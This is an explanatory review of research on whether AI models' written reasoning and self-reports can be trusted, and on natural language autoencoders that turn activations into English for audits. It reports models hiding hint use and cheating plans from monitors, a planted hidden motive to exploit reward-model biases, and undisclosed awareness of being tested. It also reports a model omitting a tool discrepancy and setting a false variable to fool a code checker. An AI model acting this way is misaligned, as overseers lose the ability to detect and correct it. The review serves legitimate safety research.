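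All eleven models followed the simple hints more often than chance, often without mentioning them. Dhoot and colleagues measured this by taking the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, then subtracting how often it chose the same answer without any hint. For GPT-5.5, this difference was 38 percentage points with simple hints, the highest of any model, but only 5 with complex ones. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it almost always showed the calculation. Qwen3.5-122B was the clearest exception to the low results with complex hints, at 17 points, although it received a different kind of complex hint.

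This is the best evidence for relying on self-reports, though the experiment can't show why unacknowledged use of the hints fell. Models might have been unable to solve the formula without writing out the steps, as Emmons and colleagues would expect, or they might have solved it without writing but used the result less often. Only the first explanation would guarantee that dangerous plans appear in writing.

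Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed to write, by comparing its accuracy at decoding hints with and without a chain of thought. For hints that involved multiplying large numbers, writing raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. (These hints were easier than they looked, because decoding them required only the remainder after dividing the product by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number.) A task that requires one model to write out its reasoning may therefore not require another to, and models that can do more reasoning without writing will have less need to write it down.

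The models tended to show their work even when they didn't need to. For every combination of model and type of decoding problem, they followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30 per cent of the time. This is reassuring for now, but showing work is easier to train away when a model can solve the problem without it.

### Why monitors read it anyway

A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. An auditor who finds a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning has learned something important, even if the model left out five other influences on its answer. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone reading the reasoning can detect what a model is doing. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that reasoning can be very informative in this way without matching the model's internal computation. Another study that Young cites found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged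 harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. If that pattern is common, a model that acknowledges few hints on average may still usually acknowledge the ones auditors care about most.

Written reasoning is also quick to check. Anyone with access can read it without training an SAE or recording activations, and another language model can search millions of transcripts for signs of trouble. Interpreting circuits takes far longer, so for a long task, written reasoning may be the only account of the whole process that anyone has time to read.

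Monitoring is harder when a model works as an agent, because much of what influences it comes from emails, files and other material it retrieves through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models information about a person's preferences, such as their politics, and then asked for an opinion on a related question. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as an email chain. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, rather than only mentioning the preference.

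All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Failure to notice the preference doesn't explain this, because in a separate test each of the 11 models that Gema and colleagues checked could identify it from the material more than 80 per cent of the time. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them record the decision more often. A test that puts hints in the user's message may therefore make an agent's reasoning look more trustworthy than it is.

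### What training rewards

Self-reports are useful for monitoring only if training doesn't reward reasoning for how it looks. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing a set of software tests and loses 1 point if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. If it cheats, it gets 0 points when it writes down the plan and 1 when it doesn't. An honest attempt that passes the tests half the time gets 0.5 on average. The penalty is meant to discourage cheating, but the model scores highest by cheating without writing down the plan. Baker and colleagues found that a model trained against a monitor can keep misbehaving after its reasoning stops revealing it.

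Developers can avoid this by reading the reasoning without using it to set rewards, but ordinary training may also have some effect. Dhoot and colleagues ran their simple-hint test on versions of OLMo-3 that its developers had published from several stages of training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, it followed hints 19 per cent of the time and did not acknowledge doing so in 43 per cent of those cases. Its reasoning often described the conflict openly, such as when its own calculation gave C but it went with B because of the metadata. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some answers over others, it followed hints only 15 per cent of the time but did not acknowledge doing so in 57 per cent of those cases. It tended to construct a derivation of the hinted answer and present it as its own.

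Multiplying the rates shows that the model used hints without acknowledging them on about 8 or 9 per cent of questions at each of these stages, and on about 5 per cent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Overall, training made unacknowledged use slightly less common, but when a hint did influence the model, a reader was somewhat less likely to find out. These results come from one family of models, so they don't show that preference training always has this effect.

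Even without such pressure, a chain of thought might not mean what it appears to mean. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary to human readers. Dhoot and colleagues checked whether the models wrote out their calculations in readable form, so their results provide little evidence about a model that learned a private code.

The evidence on the newest models is mixed. Dhoot and colleagues found that none of the models they tested had learned to do hard calculations without writing them down, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen for GPT-6 Astra. Because results differ so much between models, developers need to repeat these tests for each new one.

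### Training a model to explain itself

If models give bad explanations because they learned from human ones, developers could try training them on better examples. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues used interpretability methods to find out what a model was doing, then trained a copy of it to give those results in English.

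In one task, the researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions and checked whether they changed the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. It got both parts right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, a similar-sized model from another family, after the same training. Without the training, Qwen was right only 9 per cent of the time, mainly because it almost never predicted a change, although the hint mattered in about half the cases. So Qwen had access to the information needed for a better self-report, but ordinary training hadn't taught it to give one.

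The researchers also trained explainer models to describe SAE features. They put a feature's direction where a word's embedding would normally go and trained the explainer to write the feature's existing label, which makes the explainer a kind of verbalizer. They compared several explainers on features and activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Explainer | Match with existing labels | How well descriptions predict activations |
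|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger version | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 40 | 43 |

(Both scores are out of 100. The activation scores come from whole activations, which the explainers never saw in training. The untrained model's scores are its best of five attempts.)

Li and colleagues take these results as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals, so that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. The advantage is large for whole activations, where a much bigger model did worse. Learning to explain itself also takes a model less training data. Llama reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final scores with 1,024 training features per layer, less than 1 per cent of the total.

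A model trained on labels also learns their faults. On the SAE features, the trained Llama's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the labels it had learned from, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in the labels. But the model was still learning to write the kind of description that the labelling method produces. If that method had labelled the half-disappointed, half-hedging feature from the hotel review "disappointment", the model would have learned to say "disappointment" too. The hint task is less prone to this problem, because its training data record what the model did when the hint was removed, and no one had to choose a word for a concept.

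Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must always check a model's explanations of itself with more rigorous methods. They also warn that more accurate explanations could lead people to rely on them too much.

### Whether this is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that researchers had been too quick to credit models with introspection. They set two conditions for introspection. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and it must come from a representation of those states as the model's own, which they call second-order computation. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in an activation became unusually large. Its reports might be very accurate, but few people would say it was introspecting.

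They accept that models explain their own internals better than other models do, but attribute this to architecture. A model already works with its own activations, while any other model first has to learn how to read them. The results from Li and colleagues fit this explanation. The earlier version of Llama did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, presumably because their activations are so similar. The larger Llama's score on whole activations rose from 13 to 34 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. In the hint task, Qwen may have worked out what it would answer without the hint and reported that, much as a person can predict their own reaction to a joke by imagining hearing it.

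Singh and colleagues also re-examined two experiments that others had presented as evidence of introspection. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples and asked it to sort new ones. The model did well, but so did simple classifiers that saw only the words' initial embeddings, before the model had processed them. The model could therefore have been sorting by meaning. When Singh and colleagues made groups unrelated to meaning, its accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the larger group.

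The other experiment, by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic in 2025, found that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had added a concept to their activations. Nobody could do this from the prompt alone, so it meets the first condition. But the models might only have detected that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. If the models could specifically detect changes to their activations, they should have responded to these trials differently. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported that someone had altered their activations, but they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart, even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options.

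Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used, so that model might have passed their experiment. They conclude only that current evidence doesn't establish introspection, and they expect that researchers could train models to make the distinction. Their second condition is hard to apply because they offer no direct test for it and say that passing their experiment isn't enough to meet it.

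An auditor often doesn't need to settle whether a model's report is introspective, because it can be accurate either way. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that shows how useful such reports might be. The researchers trained GPT-4o to choose among things like condos and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave randomly chosen weights to five attributes. The training data contained only the choices. When the researchers asked the model how much weight it gave each attribute, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights its choices revealed, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for kinds of choice that those examples hadn't covered. Models without the original training couldn't guess the weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result. The model may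 have recalled facts about itself stored during training, without observing its decisions as it made them. Its reports were still informative, and the researchers could check them against its choices without examining its internals.

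## Translating activations into English

Plunkett and colleagues could check GPT-4o's reports about itself against its choices. Auditors rarely have a record of choices to check against, and a model trained to conceal something may leave it out of its reports. A verbalizer works from the model's activations, so it doesn't depend on those reports.

### Asking questions about an activation

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. No dataset of true facts about activations existed, so they created one. They gave the model under study an instruction, such as to build a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply, and recorded activations from the conversation. Because they knew the instruction, they knew roughly how to answer questions like "How does the assistant engage the user?"

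Karvonen and colleagues later called such models activation oracles and added more training tasks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which an oracle is also trained to answer classification questions and to predict the words that come before or after the activations it reads.

If a researcher asks whether the hotel reviewer is disappointed, an oracle could recover the review's words from the activation and answer from those alone. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion. To discourage it, they had a language model split the studied model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that the activations from the first part might answer but its words should not. On their own benchmark, where guessing scores 0, training on these questions raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310.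 Other changes, such as supplying activations from five neighbouring layers, brought it to 0.435. The answers became much less vague, but Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal.

### A round trip through English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in English without being asked questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the version that Anthropic developed for its audits. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and a second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that text alone. If the reconstructor succeeds, the text must contain a good deal of information about the activation.

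Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in the place where one word's embedding would normally go. It then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the text inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original. (The map is necessary because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the reconstructor's own activation represents a prompt with a description in it, which is not the state anyone wants.)

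Training minimises the average squared error

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average, and an FVE of 1 means it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

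Take the hotel review's activation, (4, 3, 2), and suppose that the average activation is (2, 2, 2). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. If the verbalizer writes "mild disappointment" and the reconstructor turns this into (3, 2, 2), the error is 2 and the FVE is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If it writes "lukewarm praise that stops short of a complaint" and the reconstructor produces (4, 2, 2), the error is 1 and the FVE is 0.8. (A real FVE averages over many activations, which the researchers first scale to length 1.)

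The reconstructor learns from this error by ordinary regression, which moves its guess closer to the right activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the openly released NLAs, it writes several descriptions of each activation and becomes more likely to write the ones that led to smaller errors than the others. In the hotel example, "lukewarm praise" would lead to a smaller error than "mild disappointment", so the verbalizer would become more likely to write it.

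The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, leaving 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount.

Chalnev independently invented nearly the same design and found that his system's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, he took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

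### Keeping the text readable

The loss doesn't require the verbalizer to write in English. It could write "blue blue 7" for lukewarm praise if the reconstructor learned to decode it. In early experiments that started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. In some runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

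Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a warm start before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that stop at a random point and lists the features that a language model must be "thinking about" there. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

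Opus 4.5 isn't given the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. The researchers say that their prompt deliberately "leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with topic headings, survives all later training, and some of their assumptions about what matters to a language model may survive too. If a model draws a distinction that Opus 4.5 would leave out, the verbalizer has to learn to mention it during reinforcement learning, which requires that mentioning it helps.

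A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from this starting point. In the follow-up study by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the penalty is 0.01 times the KL divergence from the warm-started verbalizer. To calculate KL divergence, take texts written by the current verbalizer, find how many times more likely it is to write each one than the starting verbalizer was, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. A text that has become twice as likely contributes 0.7, while gibberish that has become 10²⁰ times as likely contributes 46. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty discourages descriptions that the reconstructor can exploit but no person can understand.

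The verbalizer's readable English could still contain a code, for instance in the order of its points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words. The prose got worse during training. The researchers suspect that applying a logarithm to the reward contributed, because informal runs without it learned more slowly but produced better writing at the same FVE.

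### Replies in Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. When researchers applied an NLA to a transcript that ended in Russian, the texts it produced suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This idea appeared before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

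They then counted how often the verbalizer's texts mentioned foreign languages for five such transcripts, one for each language. The texts persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. A verbalizer that mentioned foreign languages at random would not have produced this pattern.

The early mentions suggested that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. This would have taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data like this.

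Anyone with access to the data could confirm that it was malformed, so this case doesn't depend on trusting the verbalizer. But because the confirmation comes from the data, it is stronger evidence about where the behaviour came from than about what the model represented when it read this prompt. An engineer who saw only the Russian replies might also have thought to check the data for mismatched languages, so without a comparison it is hard to know how much time the NLA saved.

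### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku plans a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" before it begins the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same line. At the line break, the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To test whether the rabbit in the text had anything to do with the rhyme, they edited the text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", gave both versions to the reconstructor and took the difference:

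Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Dividing Δ by its length leaves only its direction, and α sets the size of the push relative to the activation. If the activation has length 10 and α is 0.5, the push has length 5.

At that strength and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines made little sense, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues located the plan.

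This is causal evidence for the parts of the text that the researchers edited, but not for the rest. The original text also quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Since the edited text kept that line, its effects should largely cancel when the researchers subtract one rebuilt activation from the other. So the steering could work equally well whether the unedited claims were true or false.

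The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so steering might only have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction, although the edit didn't ask for an odd number. However, changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often Opus gave even numbers, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

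### A calculation and a hint of deception

In another transcript from the Opus 4.6 audit, a user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different answer, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The verbalizer's texts suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Because these references did not appear earlier, the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to mislead the user.

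They then checked the calculation with an attribution graph. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and this earlier result influenced the final answer more than the tool's output did. The graph confirmed the claim about arithmetic, but the claim about deception still depended on how the researchers interpreted one English word and its position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs first to generate hypotheses, then testing them with slower methods.

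### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle will shut it down and that Kyle is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning didn't mention a test. But the verbalizer's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

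Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens using transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript, generated a text for each token's activation and had a language model judge whether the text showed awareness of an evaluation. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its 50 texts did. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 per cent of them.

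Counting a transcript on the strength of one text requires a very low error rate. If each text had an independent probability p of a false alarm, a transcript would have a probability of

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per text, the measurement would flag about 40 per cent of all transcripts. The researchers ran the same measurement on Anthropic's internal coding sessions to find the actual level of noise. It flagged 2 of 50, or 4 per cent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

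Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 per cent for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, the figure was below 1 per cent.

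The 5 per cent line is close to the noise floor of 4 per cent, which comes from two flags in only 50 sessions. A true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent could plausibly produce that count. Evaluation results just above the line may therefore be noise, but the SWE-bench result is less likely to be.

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus believed it was being tested, so the researchers made three changes that should affect that belief and checked whether the measurement changed accordingly.

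| Change | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Higher or lower | As expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

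These results suggest that the measurement probably has something to do with evaluation awareness, but they allow other explanations. One rewrite turned a formal chemistry question from the GPQA benchmark into a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. A verbalizer that only summarised the prompt would also have stopped mentioning GPQA. In the steering experiment, the researchers added the direction for "this is a test" themselves, so the verbalizer's response shows that it can report this direction when the direction is strong, but not that the direction was already present.

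The English label "evaluation awareness" also covers more than one thing. The judge applied it to both "this is a safety evaluation context" and "Consistent with swebench task format". A model can recognise a familiar type of exercise without expecting anyone to check how it behaves. The label doesn't separate the two, but this is the difference that matters most to a safety researcher, because only a model that expects a check has a reason to behave better than usual.

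The measurement can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model expressed in its own reasoning, because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response that runs to thousands. Even where the model had written down its suspicion, the English texts for the neighbouring tokens didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the results to compare evaluations, and warn that a score of 20 per cent does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time.

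The researchers could have asked Opus afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They preferred the NLA because the question could lead Opus to notice clues it hadn't put together while responding, and because a deceptive model might lie. They accept that linear probes might pass the same checks.

### Auditing a model with a planted motive

Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor must discover that the model knows about these biases and exploits them, not just notice a symptom such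 as chocolate in every recipe.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this task to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied whether the agent could use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data, and trained the NLA and the SAE only on generic text.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12–15% success, against less than 3% without it | No reliable benefit |
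| All stages | Higher success | No reliable benefit |
| Only the first stage, which included the invented documents | No benefit | No reliable benefit |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found texts that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connects them. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but it helped them see what the habits had in common.

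Agents that could search only the first stage of data did better than agents that could search all of it. Those limited to the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, while those with all the data mostly searched the later stages. When the incriminating data is available and easy to find, searching it works better than any of these ways of reading activations.

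Without the data, even agents with an NLA failed at least 85 per cent of the time. An auditor could run the agent repeatedly. Ten independent runs, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one correct report about 75 per cent of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise it among about nine wrong ones.

The comparison between the NLA and the SAE was fair in that both used the same layer and neither was trained on the invented documents. But the researchers chose a layer just before the midpoint of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When NLAs were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, as in most of the team's other experiments, their explanations mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and might need to train several NLAs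 to find out.

The NLA also had an advantage over the SAE because its two halves started as copies of the misaligned Haiku, so their weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and describe NLA training as drawing out the model's latent knowledge. An auditor may not care whether the knowledge came from the activation or the verbalizer's weights, since both lead to the hidden motive, but the source matters for the claim that the text translates the activation. When the activation represents chocolate in a recipe, the verbalizer might just reproduce what it learned from the documents that mention chocolate.

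A control could separate these explanations. If researchers ran the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku writing a chocolate recipe, any mention of reward-model bias would have to come from the verbalizer. They could also initialize an NLA from the ordinary Haiku and use it on the misaligned one. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs work on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original model without retraining, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tried. This control might therefore be practical, although training on invented documents may change a model more than light fine-tuning does.

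Success rates from earlier audits of the same Haiku are not comparable with these. Bricken and colleagues used a different auditing agent, which succeeded with an SAE trained on the misaligned model's own data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which could have helped either tool. The experiment therefore shows only that an SAE trained on generic data didn't help at this layer, not that English explanations are better in general.

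### The case for English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' first argument for NLAs is that English has an open vocabulary. If an SAE's dictionary has no feature for lukewarm praise, a researcher might see one feature for disappointment and another for hedging. A verbalizer can combine words in ways that nobody chose in advance, such as "polite but reserved, like a weak job reference". This partly answers Hewitt and colleagues' worry that existing words will force machine concepts into human ones.

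Blasi Núñez and colleagues provide some evidence that verbalizers describe what is in an activation rather than only summarising a text. They gave NLAs activations made by adding and subtracting others, as in the analogy king − man + woman = queen. The NLAs' descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. No passage of text had produced these activations, so the verbalizer had none to recover. However, people and machines are likely to share concepts like "queen".

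NLAs also remove the step of labelling features. A researcher can read a verbalizer's text immediately, search it by keyword or have a language model summarise thousands of texts. But a phrase such as "lukewarm praise" may refer to different things in two of a verbalizer's descriptions, whereas researchers can test a feature label on new examples and correct it. Someone who wants to learn the model's concept still has to work out what the activations described with that phrase have in common.

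The third argument is that nobody has to ask the right question. It is hard to imagine the researchers asking an activation oracle about the user's native language before they had looked into the Russian replies. Questions also supply hints, so an oracle asked whether the model thought the user was Russian could have guessed yes. In the researchers' own tests, rewording a question moved oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a particular answer about electronic locks, the oracle invented a theory about memorable brand names.

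The two methods can be combined by starting an oracle from an NLA. Bauer and colleagues expect NLA training to become a better foundation for oracles than predicting nearby words, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it is. Oracles that started from the Opus 4.6 NLA beat those with no such preparation, but oracles that first learned to reproduce the preceding words were often competitive with them and took less compute to train.

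Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that NLAs have serious limits. The verbalizer's output includes made-up details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single claims. Because the verbalizer is a black box, nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which sentence, or whether the verbalizer inferred more than the activation contains. An NLA describes what one activation represents but not the algorithm that produced it, so it can't replace a circuit like the one for Haiku's addition. NLAs also take a lot of compute to run on long transcripts, and some information may be impossible to put into words.

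### Later audits and open models

In the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features among the tools it tried. In the next audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, a verbalizer contributed to some of the most striking findings. In one task, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and set a variable called No_macro_used to "True" at the top of its script. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the verbalizer's text described a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", according to the blog post *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*.

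The post concludes that the model reasoned about deception internally. This is plausible, partly because the variable did nothing in the script and had a false value, which anyone can see without an NLA. The NLA's text adds an account of the motive, which is harder to check. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card, notes that Anthropic treated consistent mentions of a concept across positions as solid evidence. Repetition does make random inventions less likely, but a verbalizer that misreads one activation may misread similar ones in the same way, so matching texts are not independent evidence.

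Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, with apparently modest effects on its behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing add that researchers used NLAs to find cases of this reasoning where neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. In the card, Anthropic calls its evidence of this unspoken awareness preliminary.

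People outside Anthropic can try NLAs for two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, on the website Neuronpedia, as Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. Users can test a description by editing either side of a conversation and seeing how the verbalizer's text changes. Lin and Chanin also gave the verbalizer SAE feature directions in place of activations, and it produced reasonable labels for some of them without being trained to do so. But when they gave the reconstructor existing feature labels, it almost always produced vectors very different from the features' real directions. Lin and Chanin describe these trials as unscientific and don't know why the labelling sometimes works.

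Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs can reveal things that a model doesn't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. Qwen read either the original text or only an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question. This is good evidence that the activations contained information that Qwen didn't use in its answers. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate when it read the original text than Qwen was with either source, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for such questions.

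They also gave the NLA activations from many layers and a summary of earlier positions, which improved its results on most of their tests. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they did this only briefly at the end.

Every score improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind Qwen's answers to maths problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that these details contribute little to rebuilding the activation, so the verbalizer replaces them with more useful ones.

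## Whether the translation is true

Bazzani and Mossing suspect that NLA training discards accurate details that do little for reconstruction. If so, the same incentive could keep false details whenever they help reconstruction. In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld generalized this worry, objecting that a text can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still describe it wrongly.

### Finding a state and describing it

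Their example is a text that links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, because the reconstructor can use it to build roughly the right activation. The second part is a claim about what the state does. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out, but that doesn't show what he did on the night of the crime.

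The hotel example shows how the score treats the second part. From the text "lukewarm praise that stops short of a complaint", the reconstructor produced (4, 2, 2) instead of (4, 3, 2), a squared error of 1 and a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.8. Suppose the verbalizer adds "and the model is about to guess three stars". This is true, but it doesn't change the reconstruction, so the FVE stays at 0.8. If the verbalizer instead adds "and the model is estimating the reviewer's income", the clause is false but happens to move the reconstruction to (4, 2.2, 2). The squared error falls to 0.64 and the FVE rises to 0.87, so training would favour the false clause.

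An intervention could test the two clauses separately. If the state leads the model to guess three stars, changing the state should change the guess. If the model is estimating the reviewer's income, the same change should also affect its answers to questions about that income.

One could reply that claims about purpose do affect the score. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a verbalizer's text, the reconstructed activation changed enough to alter Opus 4.6's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that the edit only shows that the two words correspond to different activations. To learn what the state does, the researchers still had to steer the model and observe its output. Even then, Opus may have responded to the added direction much as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised, in which case the state need not be a belief about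 rewards.

Šekrst and Geld describe a psychology experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. Many people didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers could tell that these reasons were wrong because they had a record of the original choice. Someone reading a verbalizer's account of a model's motives usually has no such record to check it against.

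The objection shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, but it doesn't show how often verbalizers' claims are false or how well the score separates true claims from false ones in practice.

### One false claim at a time

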